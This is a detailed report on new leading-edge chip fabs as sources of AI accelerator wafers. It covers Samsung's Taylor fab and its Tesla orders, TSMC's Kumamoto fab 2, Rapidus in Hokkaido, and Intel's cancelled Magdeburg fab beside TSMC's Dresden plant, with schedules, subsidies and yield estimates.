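The case for Intel is that chip designers can't get enough wafers from TSMC. Ben Bajarin of the research firm Creative Strategies told CNBC that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were struggling to get TSMC capacity for their own server processors, according to Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC*. Low yields may matter less in a shortage, since an accelerator sells for far more than the cost of its share of a wafer. The US government also has political and financial reasons to encourage American companies to use Intel.

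The case against moving from TSMC to Intel is that chip designers would give up a proven supplier for an unproven one. Neither company publishes yields that outsiders can compare, but TSMC has made large AI dies in volume for years. A delay could hurt an accelerator designer more than a high price per chip, because its competitors release new products almost every year. Intel also sells processors and AI chips that compete with those of its potential customers.

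SemiAnalysis expects TSMC's N3 shortage to last until about early 2028. A design moved to Intel now would reach production after that, and the shortage is a good reason to switch only if it lasts longer than the move takes. TSMC's Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, which makes Intel useful as a second source. But a designer can get that benefit by moving a less important chip first and keeping its best accelerator at TSMC.

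Intel can help AI companies sooner by selling them its own server processors. A cloud company that buys Xeons instead of making its own processors on N3 frees those N3 wafers for accelerators, and nobody has to redesign a chip. For now, Intel's own wafer shortage limits how many Xeons it can sell.

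## Samsung in Taylor, Texas

By March 2025 Samsung had built more than 90% of a fab in Taylor, near Austin, but it had no major customer for the chips. Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract that July, and Samsung now plans volume production on its 2 nm process in 2027. Tesla wants the chips mainly for cars and robots, so the fab will add little to the supply of AI accelerators unless other customers buy some of its output.

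### A fab without customers

Samsung mainly makes memory chips, but it also makes logic chips for other companies. It is a distant second in that business, with 5.9% of worldwide revenue in the second quarter of 2026 compared with TSMC's 72.5%, according to The Tribune's *Samsungs US chip plant nears trial run in December*.

Samsung's *Investment in Fabrication Plant* (2021), a regulatory filing, put the cost of the Taylor fab at $17 billion. Construction would begin in the first half of 2022 and mass production in the second half of 2024. Samsung (2021) expected to make chips there for phones, 5G, high-performance computing and AI. The start date then slipped repeatedly:

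| Date of statement or report | Expected start | Reported reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Mass production in the second half of 2024 | – |
| February 2024 | 2025 | No federal subsidy yet |
| By July 2025 | 2026 | No customers, and a switch from 4 nm to 2 nm |
| October 2026 | Operation by the end of 2026, mass production in 2027 | None given |

Samsung received its final subsidy award in December 2024 but still left the building without most of its tools. The lack of a subsidy therefore can't explain the later delays, though TrendForce's *Opening of TSMC Kumamoto Plant Nears, Yet Delay in Arizona Plant* (2024) attributed the first delay to it.

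The lack of customers is a better explanation. Samsung postponed deliveries of ASML's lithography machines because it had no big orders, according to a Reuters report in Daily Dispatch (2025). Samsung writes off equipment over five years (EconoTimes, *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026*, 2026), so idle tools would cost it about a fifth of their price each year.

Samsung's construction arm reported the building 91.8% complete in March 2025, but moved the completion deadline from April 2024 to the end of October 2025, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Delays Texas Fab Launch Amid Client Shortage* (2025). Unnamed sources blamed a lack of customers in a Nikkei Asia article, which Nenni reposted in *Samsung delaying completion of US chip plant due to lack of customers* (2025). The construction documents confirm the delay but not its cause.

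Samsung also changed its plan for the fab from 4 nm chips to 2 nm, according to Engadget's *Samsung's Texas chip plant is reportedly delayed due to lack of customers*. A 4 nm fab would have competed directly with TSMC's first Phoenix fab, which was already in production.

### A smaller federal award

In April 2024 the Commerce Department offered Samsung up to $6.4 billion. That December, NIST announced a final award of up to $4.745 billion, about a quarter less. The department said the cut reflected Samsung's smaller investment plans, according to *US finalizes up to $6.35 billion in chips awards for Samsung Electronics* (Shepardson, 2024).

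The Taylor plan no longer seems to include packaging. SEMI (2024), the chip industry's trade association, listed an advanced packaging plant in Taylor among the projects in the preliminary deal. The project page for the final award, NIST's *Samsung Electronics (Texas)*, lists two 2 nm fabs and a research fab in Taylor, plus an expansion of Samsung's older site in Austin, but no packaging plant. Accelerator dies made in Taylor would therefore probably have to be packaged elsewhere, as those from TSMC's Phoenix fab are.

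The final award equals about 13% of the $37 billion that Samsung expects to spend on these projects. The department pays it in installments as Samsung meets construction, technology, production and commercial milestones, so Samsung can collect only part of the money for an empty fab. The award is also small compared with Samsung's current operating profit, which was about $80 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, almost 17 times the award.

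### Tesla's order

Samsung announced a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 without naming the customer. Elon Musk then said the customer was Tesla and that Samsung would dedicate the Texas fab to AI6, Tesla's next-generation AI chip. The deal runs through 2033, according to Engadget's *Samsung wins $16.5 billion deal to make Tesla's AI6 chips*.

The order is large for a fab with no customers but modest for a leading-edge plant. Neither company has published a price per wafer. If Tesla pays $20,000 to $30,000, a plausible range for 2 nm, the contract covers 550,000 to 825,000 wafers, or about 7,000 to 11,000 a month if spread evenly from mid-2027 to the end of 2033. Musk called the contract value "just the bare minimum" and said actual output would probably be several times higher, though he is also planning his own chip factory, Terafab.

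Tesla has since given Samsung work on an earlier chip, AI5. When Musk announced the Samsung deal, he said TSMC would make AI5, first in Taiwan and then in Arizona (The Express Tribune, 2025). Three months later, TrendForce's *Samsung 3Q Profit Hits 3-Year High on Memory, Foundry* (2025) cited reports that Samsung would make AI5 in Taylor. In April 2026, Musk said Tesla had sent the design to both TSMC and Samsung.

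The clearest evidence that Taylor will make AI5 is a LinkedIn post, since deleted, by a Samsung engineer, James Kim. According to Nam (2026), in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*, Kim announced the tape-out of Samsung's version, meaning that the design was ready for manufacturing, and said Taylor would make the chip on Samsung's 2 nm process. Samsung declined to comment. An AI5 prototype that Musk had shown earlier carried a marking from Korea, so Samsung did not need Taylor to make the first samples.

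### Cars, robots and possibly data centers

Samsung already makes Tesla's AI4 chip, which runs the company's Full Self-Driving software, according to RCR Wireless' *Samsung scores $16.5 billion AI chip deal with Tesla* (2025). Tesla wants the newer chips for vehicles and robots. A chip in a car runs a finished model on data from the car's sensors. It must work within the car's power supply and budget, normally without HBM. AI labs need chips that have very fast memory and can exchange data with thousands of other chips. Tesla's chips are AI hardware in a broad sense, but a lab like OpenAI or Anthropic could not use them in place of Nvidia GPUs.

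Tesla could use some of the chips in data centers. In August 2025 Musk suggested putting many AI6 chips on one board to train Tesla's own models. If that works, Tesla would need fewer Nvidia accelerators, which would leave more for other buyers.

Taylor could also help AI companies by taking work from TSMC. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that Tesla was developing both AI5 and AI6 for production at Samsung and TSMC. Each wafer that Tesla orders from Samsung instead of TSMC could free one at TSMC for another customer. But even if all 11,000 wafers a month replaced orders at TSMC, they would equal only about 4% of the 260,000 extra wafers a month that AI might need by 2030.

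### When does production start?

In September 2026, *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) reported that the fab had started production early. Later reports don't support this. On October 29, Samsung told investors that the fab had begun running its cleanroom and moving in tools, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026). In November, *Samsung's Texas fab may begin trial runs in December* (Wang, 2026) reported that trial runs, part of the qualification stage, might begin in mid-to-late December.

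A Samsung spokesperson confirmed in October that the fab would be "fully operational" by the end of 2026, according to The Tribune. If trial runs only start in December, "fully operational" can't mean full output, or even production for sale.

The dates for commercial production also differ. EconoTimes reported in December that Samsung planned full-scale production for early 2027, but The Tribune gives the second half of 2027 for AI6. *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동* (권, 2026) reports that Samsung told investors a large customer's new 2 nm product would enter mass production in that same half. Samsung did not name the customer, but the date fits AI6.

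Taylor may make some AI5 chips in the first half of 2027, but substantial volume is more realistic in the second half, about three years later than Samsung first planned. If the ramp takes the usual one to two years, the fab will reach full output between mid-2028 and the end of 2029.

### What the early building was worth

If volume production begins in the second half of 2027, it will come 24 to 29 months after Tesla signed in July 2025. If Samsung had only started construction that month, Exyte's estimate of 38 months for a US fab would have put the first wafers in September 2028. Starting early would therefore save roughly 9 to 14 months.

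Although the building was over 90% complete, Samsung still had to install tools for a newer node and prepare its 2 nm process for Texas, and Tesla had to finish designing its chips. Samsung's version of AI5 reached tape-out only in mid-2026, so even a fully equipped fab would have had no finished 2 nm design from Tesla to manufacture in 2025.

The prospect of a subsidy may have helped persuade Samsung to build in the US. In its 2021 announcement, Samsung thanked the Biden administration and Congress for supporting federal incentives. But Samsung built most of the fab before the award was final, then waited for a customer before equipping it, so the award itself did not start production.

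### How yield changes the output

The usual figure for Samsung's 2 nm yield is above 60%, but the evidence for it is weak. Nam called it a "market assumption" and thought Kim's post about AI5 supported it. The post gave no yield, but Samsung probably wouldn't move an important customer's chip to 2 nm if the process were failing badly. The figure also doesn't specify a die size, and it presumably describes Samsung's fabs in Korea, because Taylor hasn't started production. In October, Samsung still listed stabilizing its 2 nm yield as work to do.

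The table shows how much yield matters for a fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 large dies. The wafer figure is only an example.

| Yield | Working dies per month | Wafers needed for the same output at 80% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 600,000 | 12,500 |
| 60% | 720,000 | 15,000 |
| 80% | 960,000 | 20,000 |

At 50% yield, 20,000 wafers produce as many working chips as 12,500 wafers at 80%. Raising the yield from 50% to 80% would increase output by 60% without adding wafer capacity.

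If the 60% yield is for a phone processor of about 110 square millimeters, the simple defect model applied earlier to Intel's 18A gives a yield of only about 2% for an accelerator die of 800 square millimeters. This estimate does not account for spare circuits.

### Orders from AI companies

Samsung says it has won 2 nm orders from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. *Samsung Q3 2026 Revenue Surges 127% to KRW 195.3 Trillion* (Baburajan, 2026) describes these as orders for high-performance computing. Samsung expects to win more than twice as many 2 nm projects in 2026 as in 2025. It has not named the hyperscalers or said which fab will make their chips.

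Taylor could get some of this work because Samsung's existing fabs are filling up. The company expects demand for its 8 nm and newer processes to exceed capacity in 2027. But if designers need as long to prepare a chip for Samsung as they would to move one to Intel, accelerators that new customers order in late 2026 would be finished in 2029 or at the very start of 2030.

Reports about particular AI customers are less certain. Nam mentions reports that Samsung could make Anthropic's own AI chips. In *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, Liang (2026) describes Broadcom as a potential 2 nm customer and argues that its orders depend on how well Taylor performs. Broadcom helps Google and others design accelerators. Chiam and colleagues say Samsung has entered Nvidia's data center supply chain, but they don't connect this to Taylor. No company has publicly confirmed an order for data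 center accelerators from the Texas fab.

Low yields and a lack of large customers have also made contract chipmaking expensive for Samsung. Analysts believed the business was still losing money in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026). Samsung can easily afford to continue with its memory profits, and accelerator orders would help fill the new capacity.

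### The second fab

In July 2026, Samsung said it would break ground on a second Taylor fab by the end of the year and begin mass production in 2030 (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to break ground on 2nd fab in Taylor*). In October, a Samsung executive said the building would be about 1.5 times as large as the first. Construction was due to begin in November, and Samsung had already laid some of the foundations while building the first fab (서, *삼성전자, 美 테일러 2공장 내달 착공…1.5배 키워 '2나노 승부'*).

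Samsung's second fab in Taylor should receive its first tools in February 2029, according to a Korean newspaper report summarized in TradingPedia's *Samsung 2nd Texas Fab Tapped for AMD, Nvidia HBM Supply* (2026). With production starting in 2030, the fab would probably reach full output in 2031 or 2032. The Commerce Department expects all the subsidized facilities to be operational by 2030, and Samsung could meet that date with the second fab running at only a small part of its capacity.

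The same newspaper reported that customers had already booked all of the second fab's output, most of it for AMD, and that the fab would make HBM base dies for AMD and Nvidia. A base die is the logic chip at the bottom of an HBM stack, which connects the memory above it to the processor. Samsung declined to comment, and The Tribune notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the contracts.

The base dies would go into accelerators, unlike most of the chips Tesla has ordered. But they do not perform an accelerator's main calculations, and they are useful only if Samsung also has enough memory dies to stack on them. Samsung expects memory to stay scarce through 2028.

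## Japan: TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto and Rapidus in Hokkaido

Japan is subsidizing two leading-edge fabs. In Kumamoto, TSMC plans to start making 3 nm chips in December 2028. In Chitose, on the island of Hokkaido, a new company called Rapidus plans to start making 2 nm chips by March 2028, but in December 2026 it postponed the versions meant for AI data centers. TSMC's fab could supply some wafers for AI accelerators in 2029, but Rapidus probably won't supply them in quantity before 2031.

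| Fab | Node | Original date | Latest date | Planned wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto, fab 1 | 22–28 nm | December 2024 | Late 2024 (met) | 45,000 |
| Kumamoto, fab 2 | 3 nm, originally 6–40 nm | October to December 2027 | December 2028 | 6,000 in the first phase |
| Rapidus, Chitose | 2 nm | 2027 | By March 2028 for standard chips, April 2028 or later for AI chips | No official figure |

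### Fab 1: on time, but not for AI

TSMC runs its Kumamoto site through Japan Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing (JASM), a joint venture in which Sony, Denso and Toyota hold minority stakes. It began building fab 1 in April 2022 and opened it in February 2024. Volume production started late that year, about 32 months after construction began, compared with 42–44 months for TSMC's first Phoenix fab.

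Japan has a record of building fabs quickly, but fab 1 was an easier project than the one in Phoenix. TSMC had been running fab 1's processes for years, and they don't need extreme-ultraviolet lithography. The chips go mainly into cars and industrial equipment, and no current AI accelerator is made with these processes. Japan's economy ministry, METI, approved a subsidy of up to ¥476 billion for the fab.

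Fab 1 is becoming even less relevant to AI. In October 2026 METI approved a new plan that drops the 12–16 nm processes and cuts the fab's planned capacity from 55,000 to 45,000 wafers a month, according to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026). TSMC is adding capacity there for image sensors, the chips that capture pictures in cameras.

### Fab 2: from car chips to 3 nm

TSMC first planned fab 2 for similar customers. The plan METI approved in February 2024 covered 6 nm, 12 nm and 40 nm chips, none of them leading edge. TSMC intended to start construction by the end of that year, but demand for car chips was weak and it waited until October 2025.

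Four months later, on February 5, 2026, Wei told Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi that fab 2 would instead make 3 nm chips. In a statement published in Culpium's *TSMC's Latest Japan Announcement Shows its Increasing Savvy* (2026), the company said it was responding to "strong demand driven by AI". TSMC had too little cleanroom space for 3 nm and a new building in Japan not yet equipped.

| Approval | Node | Wafers a month | Start |
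|---|---|---|---|
| METI, February 2024 | 6, 12 and 40 nm | 63,000, including 15,000 at 40 nm | First shipments October to December 2027 |
| Taiwan's government, March 2026 | 3 nm | 15,000 | 2028 |
| METI, October 2026 | 3 nm | 6,000 in the first phase | December 2028 |

The switch delayed production by about a year. If TSMC meets the new date, fab 2 will take 38 months from the start of construction to production, six months longer than fab 1 and about the same as the shorter estimate for TSMC's third Arizona fab. The new date is December 2028, so any further delay would push the start into 2029 and break TSMC's public promise of volume production in 2028.

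### Why only 6,000 wafers a month?

METI told reporters that capacity fell because the new chips are more advanced, and that the October approval covers only the first phase. TSMC wants to add capacity if Japan provides more support. The 15,000-wafer figure approved in Taiwan may therefore describe a later phase of the same fab.

The project's cost supports this reading. METI will pay ¥645.1 billion of an expected ¥1.70 trillion ($10.8 billion), or 38%, according to JawaPos' *TSMC Bakal Produksi Cip 3 Nanometer di Kumamoto*. The total works out to $1.8 million per wafer of monthly capacity. An April 2026 METI briefing cites press estimates that three new 2 nm fabs in Taiwan would together cost NT$900 billion (about $28 billion) and produce 45,000–60,000 wafers a month. That is only about $470,000–625,000 per wafer of monthly capacity, on a more advanced node.

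In the first phase, TSMC must be paying for a building and supporting systems that can handle many more wafers. With enough state support, total investment could rise to more than $15.7 billion. If the extra $4.9 billion raises the fab's capacity from 6,000 to 15,000 wafers a month, each wafer of added capacity will cost about $540,000, in line with the Taiwanese estimates.

TSMC can expand the fab fairly quickly once it decides to, because most of the added cost would be for tools, but it has not committed to a date. The Tribune's *TSMC plans 3nm semiconductor manufacturing at second Japan factory* quotes a company statement that TSMC will invest in phases "in response to market demand" and on the assumption that Japan's support continues. METI's budget request for the fiscal year starting in April 2027 includes money for the subsidy.

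TSMC could afford the fab without a subsidy. Its net profit in the third quarter of 2026 was $23.9 billion, more than twice the cost of the first phase. The subsidy is therefore more likely to affect how much of its 3 nm capacity TSMC puts in Japan than how much it builds worldwide.

TSMC has not named any customers for fab 2. AI companies are the most likely buyers because they are short of N3 wafers. Even if all 6,000 wafers a month from the first phase went to accelerators, they would be only about 2% of the 260,000 extra wafers a month that AI might need by 2030. At 15,000 wafers, the share would be about 6%. The dies would probably have to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging, as dies from Phoenix have.

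### Rapidus: a new company with a process from IBM

Eight large Japanese companies founded Rapidus in 2022: Toyota, Denso, Sony, NTT, NEC, SoftBank, Kioxia and MUFG Bank, according to 凤凰网's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). Rapidus aims to make leading-edge logic chips for other companies, which no Japanese company does today. It licenses its 2 nm technology from IBM, which develops chip processes but has no fab that mass-produces chips, so Rapidus cannot send its engineers to learn at a working factory the way TSMC did with its Arizona hires.

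The chips use gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds several thin, stacked sheets of silicon. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel have made such chips in volume. To separate the sheets, machines must etch away all the silicon-germanium between them without removing so much material that they damage the silicon.

| Date | Milestone | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
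| April 2025 | Pilot line starts | Done |
| July 2025 | First working 2 nm transistors | Done |
| Summer 2026 | Working memory cells | Reportedly missed |
| Early 2027 | Design kit for standard chips | Planned |
| October 2027 to March 2028 | Volume production of standard chips | Planned |
| Around 2028 | Design kit for high-performance chips | Delayed from the year ending March 2027 |
| April 2028 or later | Volume production of high-performance chips | Delayed from October 2027 to March 2028 |

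Rapidus used to give its target as 2027, but now specifies the second half of fiscal 2027. Japan's fiscal year runs from April to March, so the company can start as late as March 2028 and still meet that target.

### The money

The Japanese government has provided most of Rapidus's funding, mainly through research contracts from METI, and since early 2026 it has also bought shares.

| Source | Amount | Status |
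|---|---|---|
| Research contracts through fiscal 2025 | About ¥1.7 trillion | Committed |
| Research contracts, fiscal 2026 | ¥631.5 billion | Approved in April 2026 |
| State purchases of shares | ¥250 billion | Paid by June 2026 |
| Research contracts, fiscal 2027 | About ¥300 billion | Planned |
| Further state purchases of shares, fiscal 2027–2029 | ¥400 billion | Planned |
| Private purchases of shares | ¥167.6 billion | Paid by 32 investors by February 2026 |

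Press reports give different totals for state support because they include different items. The first three rows total ¥2.6 trillion, or about $16.5 billion, which matches the figure in TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). The 2027 contracts bring the total to about ¥2.9 trillion, close to the ¥3 trillion in some December reports. The planned share purchases, disclosed in October and reported in Qazinform's *Japan govt to invest extra 400 billion yen in Rapidus*, would raise the total to about ¥3.3 trillion.

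Private investors have put more into Rapidus than the ¥130 billion it had expected, but only a sixteenth as much as the state has. Rapidus eventually wants about ¥1 trillion from private investors and more than ¥2 trillion in private loans, some guaranteed by the state. In December, METI was considering guaranteeing ¥550 billion of loans, according to Alto Adige's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028* (2026).

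METI's funding plan of June 2026 gives no capacity in wafers per month, but Rapidus's budget suggests an upper limit. If Rapidus raises everything it hopes for, it will have about ¥6.3 trillion ($40 billion) to pay for the factory and for developing the 2 nm process and a 1.4 nm successor. If half went into the factory, and Rapidus could build as cheaply as TSMC does in Taiwan, it could afford capacity for about 32,000–43,000 wafers a month. Rapidus will probably get less capacity for that money because it is a new company.

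### Why a first fab takes longer to ramp

In Kumamoto, TSMC will install a process that by December 2028 will have been in volume production in Taiwan for six years. Rapidus, by contrast, has to find out for itself why its chips fail. Its engineers run wafers, test the dies, trace each type of failure to a tool or step, change the settings and repeat. Each round takes at least as long as a wafer spends in the fab, which is months for an advanced chip.

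The number of wafers matters too, because many faults are rare. A fault that affects one wafer in 1,000 will appear about 20 times a month in a fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month, often enough to find a pattern. On a pilot line that makes 500 wafers a month, it will appear about once every two months. TSMC can also combine what it learns from several fabs that run the same process. Until Rapidus has customers, it has little reason to run many wafers, so it learns slowly.

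Customers need a process design kit before they can finish a design, and its transistor models come from measurements of real wafers. Chip-design software companies must then certify their tools for the process. Suppliers of standard circuit blocks, such as memory interfaces, must adapt those blocks and test them in silicon. If Rapidus changes the process to raise yield, it may have to update the kit, and designers may have to redo some of their work.

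Like Intel, Rapidus needs customers to commit before it can show them good yields in volume production. But it doesn't have its own processors to fill the fab, as Intel does, or profits from memory chips, as Samsung does, so it depends on the Japanese government until outside orders arrive.

### Sixty prospects and no volume order

After the February 2026 funding round, Rapidus's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, said the company was in talks with more than 60 potential customers. Most were foreign, and many wanted chips for AI, high-performance computing or robots. He expected some of them to make announcements in the second half of 2026.

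Tenstorrent, a North American designer of AI chips, has been working with Rapidus on 2 nm technology since 2023, and Japan's Preferred Networks agreed in 2025 to explore making AI chips there. Such agreements cost a designer little compared with an order for thousands of wafers. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) found that Rapidus still had no committed volume customer in July 2026. When Rapidus explained its delay in December, it still referred to "potential customers".

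### The missing memory cells

In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Rapidus had missed an important goal, which was to show working cells of SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, by the summer. Its sources said the company still had not done so and was also struggling to control dust in its cleanroom. Hardwareluxx's *Rapidus droht Zeitplan für 2-nm-Produktion zu verfehlen* reported that the project was several months behind schedule.

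SRAM is a much harder test than a single transistor. Each cell stores one bit and usually needs six closely matched transistors. Chipmakers often measure a new process with a 256-megabit array, which contains about 1.6 billion transistors in its cells. If one transistor in a billion failed at random, only about 20% of arrays would be free of faults:

e^(−1.6) ≈ 0.20

Real arrays have spare cells, so more arrays would be usable. Still, it is a very large step from the working transistors Rapidus had in July 2025 to a working array.

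Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026) compared Rapidus with TSMC's 2 nm process:

| Date | Yield of TSMC's 2 nm test memory |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Over 50% |
| April 2024 | Over 80% |
| May 2025 | Over 90% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Volume production of chips begins |

TSMC needed 30 to 32 months to get from a 50% yield on this test to volume production. If Rapidus had reached 50% in December 2026, the same pace would put its volume production in the summer of 2029. Similarly, the memory yield of TSMC's next node, A14, was already close to 90% in July 2026, but TSMC doesn't plan volume production until 2028.

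This comparison is somewhat unfair to Rapidus. TSMC times its nodes partly to suit its customers' product launches, and waits until yields are high enough to make large orders profitable. A subsidized company could start selling chips at a much lower yield. Tom's Hardware goes too far when it concludes that Rapidus's SRAM yield is zero, because Bloomberg's sources did not specify whether the problem was with single cells, large arrays or performance. In December, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei described the problem more mildly, as slow improvement in SRAM performance.

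Rapidus has not answered the technical claims. A spokesperson said the company's research was confidential and that Rapidus was still working toward production in the second half of fiscal 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026). METI's outside reviewers judged the company's progress sufficient when they approved the 2026 budget, but that was in the spring, before the reported deadline for the memory cells.

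### Does processing one wafer at a time help?

Rapidus tells its critics that it doesn't intend to compete with TSMC on volume. In a conventional fab, some machines, such as furnaces and cleaning baths, process wafers in batches, so wafers wait until a batch is full. Rapidus processes wafers one at a time at every step, which shortens the wait and lets engineers measure each wafer and adjust the settings for the next. Koike said customers increasingly wanted these benefits and that he would not give up speed for mass production.

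Faster processing could help Rapidus learn. If a wafer takes two months instead of four, engineers can complete up to six rounds of testing and correction a year instead of three. But they learn less from each round if the fab runs few wafers, and faster rounds help little if dust causes unrelated failures. Rapidus also moves wafers on an unusual grid-based transport system, which it must get working reliably along with the manufacturing process.

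The benefit to customers depends on the product. A company that needs a few thousand wafers of a specialized chip may pay more to get them two months sooner. The designer of a large AI accelerator spends a year or more on the physical design before the first wafer enters a fab. If the chip then needs two rounds of wafers, Rapidus could save about four months out of two to three years. Such a customer also needs tens of thousands of wafers, and single-wafer machines usually process fewer per hour than batch machines.

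Packaging may be a better reason for customers to choose Rapidus. The company has built a packaging line near the fab, and ¥117.4 billion of its 2026 research money is for packaging. If it succeeds, customers could have their chips made and packaged in the same town, which they can't do in Kumamoto and can't yet do in Phoenix. They could also split an accelerator into small dies to offset a poor yield. But Rapidus would have to master packaging as a second difficult process.

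### AI chips go to the back of the line

On December 3, 2026, Rapidus confirmed that it would start production in two stages. It had planned to release separate design kits for standard and high-performance chips by March 2027, and to begin making both kinds of chips within the following year. The standard kit, for products such as cars and robots, could still arrive in early 2027. The high-performance kit, for AI data centers, won't be ready until around 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年*, which summarizes a Nikkei report.

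Rapidus attributes the change to rising demands from customers. "Advances in AI technology are proceeding at a remarkable pace," a spokesperson said, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. This is plausible but doesn't rule out technical trouble. A process that comfortably met its targets would have more room for extra requirements, and Nikkei mentioned problems with stable production as well as SRAM. The two-stage plan is sensible in itself, since TSMC also starts with easier products.

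The delay affects the chips that Rapidus most needs to sell. Nikkei expects only small volumes of standard chips in fiscal 2027 and says the large orders depend on AI. It also says the delay could endanger the company's goals of positive operating cash flow in fiscal 2029 and a stock market listing in fiscal 2031.

### When could each site supply accelerators?

If fab 2 in Kumamoto starts in December 2028, the first accelerators with its dies could ship around April 2029. TSMC's customers will already have N3 designs, which they can use in Japan once they have qualified the fab. If output rises evenly to 6,000 wafers a month during 2029, the fab will make about 36,000 wafers that year. Roughly half of those would be made early enough for the accelerators to ship before the year ends. If the ramp takes one to two years, which Wei says is usual, the first phase will reach full output between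 December 2029 and December 2030.

The earliest date for accelerators made by Rapidus depends on when chip designers get its design kit. Moving a chip to Intel would take a designer 25 to 37 months from starting work to shipping accelerators. If moving to Rapidus takes as long, a designer that gets the high-performance kit in January 2028 would ship between February 2030 and February 2031. Rapidus would need more time to raise its output and yield, so the best estimate for the first year it makes accelerator logic in quantity is 2031.

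| | Kumamoto, fab 2 | Rapidus |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with the process | Six years of volume production in Taiwan | None in volume |
| First accelerators | About April 2029 | February 2030 to February 2031 |
| First year in quantity | 2029 | 2031 |
| Main risk | TSMC adds little capacity after the first phase | Poor yield and no large customer |

Rapidus could ship earlier if a customer starts designing with a draft of the kit. A chip design begun in mid-2027 could lead to shipments between mid-2029 and mid-2030. Rapidus's own April 2028 target for high-performance chips depends on a similar early start, since it falls only months after the final kit. But the customer would have to accept that the process might still change, and would be relying on a fab that had never filled a large order to make an expensive product.

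## Europe: the cancelled fab in Magdeburg and TSMC's plant in Dresden

Europe has subsidized fabs under construction, but none is due to make logic dies for AI accelerators before 2030. In July 2025 Intel cancelled the leading-edge fab it had planned for Magdeburg, Germany. TSMC's plant in Dresden will use processes several generations too old for competitive accelerators. The European Commission proposed a leading-edge fab for AI chips in June 2026, but no company has agreed to build it.

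| Site | Company | Node | Public aid | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magdeburg, Germany | Intel | "Angstrom-era" (20A or later) | €9.9 billion promised | Cancelled |
| Dresden, Germany | TSMC with Bosch, Infineon and NXP | 28/22 nm and 16/12 nm | €5 billion | By the end of 2027 |
| Leixlip, Ireland (Fab 34) | Intel | Intel 4 and Intel 3 | None from the Chips Act for construction | Since September 2023 |
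| Proposed EU fab | None chosen | Possibly 3 nm or newer | Undecided | Pilot production 2030–2033 |

### Magdeburg: three years from announcement to cancellation

In March 2022, Intel announced plans to build two fabs in Magdeburg for €17 billion and start production in 2027. It never publicly committed to a node, saying only that the fabs would use its "Angstrom-era" technology, a label for 20A and later processes.

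| Date | Planned investment | German aid | Expected production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €17 billion | €6.8 billion | 2027 |
| June 2023 | Over €30 billion | €9.9 billion | 4–5 years after EU approval of the aid |
| September 2024 | Over €30 billion | €9.9 billion | Paused for about two years |
| July 2025 | Cancelled | Not paid | None |

Press reports on the cancellation give different figures for the aid because Germany raised its offer. Flaherty's *Intel cancels German fab, looks to sell off Edge chip business* gives the original €6.8 billion, while the news summary *Intel Cancels Europe Chip Plants, Cuts 21,000 Jobs, Posts $2.9B Loss* gives nearly €10 billion. Brussels Signal's *Intel cancels multi-billion euro chip factory in Germany* (2025) puts Intel's planned investment at €30 billion, which is the 2023 figure rather than the amount Intel first announced.

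Tan explained Intel's decision in a note to employees, *Lip-Bu Tan* (2025), writing that the company had "invested too much, too soon – without adequate demand", which left its factories scattered and underused. Intel also dropped a packaging plant in Poland. Tan kept the Ohio site, where Intel had already spent billions of dollars, but in Magdeburg it had not started on the fab itself.

The cancellation probably had no effect on AI before 2030. Under Intel's 2023 schedule, production would have started between late 2028 and late 2029 if the European Commission had approved the aid in late 2024. The two-year pause would have delayed the start to late 2030 or 2031. Intel would also have used much of the output for its own processors, as it does with 18A in Arizona.

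### Dresden: a large fab for older chips

TSMC owns 70% of the Dresden project, the European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (ESMC). Bosch, Infineon and NXP, which all supply chips to carmakers, own 10% each. TSMC announced the plant in August 2023. A year later the Commission approved €5 billion of German aid, about half the expected cost of more than €10 billion, and TSMC broke ground the same day.

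ESMC plans to make 40,000 wafers a month, more than TSMC's first Phoenix fab makes, and to reach full output in 2029. If production starts at the end of 2027, that will be about 40 months after groundbreaking. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, which runs similar processes, took 32 months.

On its July 2026 earnings call, TSMC listed Dresden under mature nodes and said the capacity was for automotive and industrial customers. Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* describes the Dresden chips less accurately, as "engraved at advanced nanometre levels".

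The most advanced process planned for Dresden is TSMC's 12 nm, which Nvidia used for its V100 in 2017, so an accelerator made there would resemble that chip. The V100's die was almost exactly the same size as that of the H100, which Nvidia released five years later on a 5 nm-class process.

| | V100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Die area | 815 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Transistors | 21 billion | 80 billion |
| 16-bit operations per second | 125 trillion | 990 trillion |
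| Maximum power | 300 watts | 700 watts |

Matching one H100 would take eight V100s, which together would draw 2,400 watts, more than three times the H100's power. Matching one B200 would take 18 V100s and more than five times the power. Each V100 also needs its own HBM and CoWoS packaging, which are already scarce. Old-node accelerators would therefore ease the shortage of logic wafers but worsen the shortages of packaging, memory and electricity.

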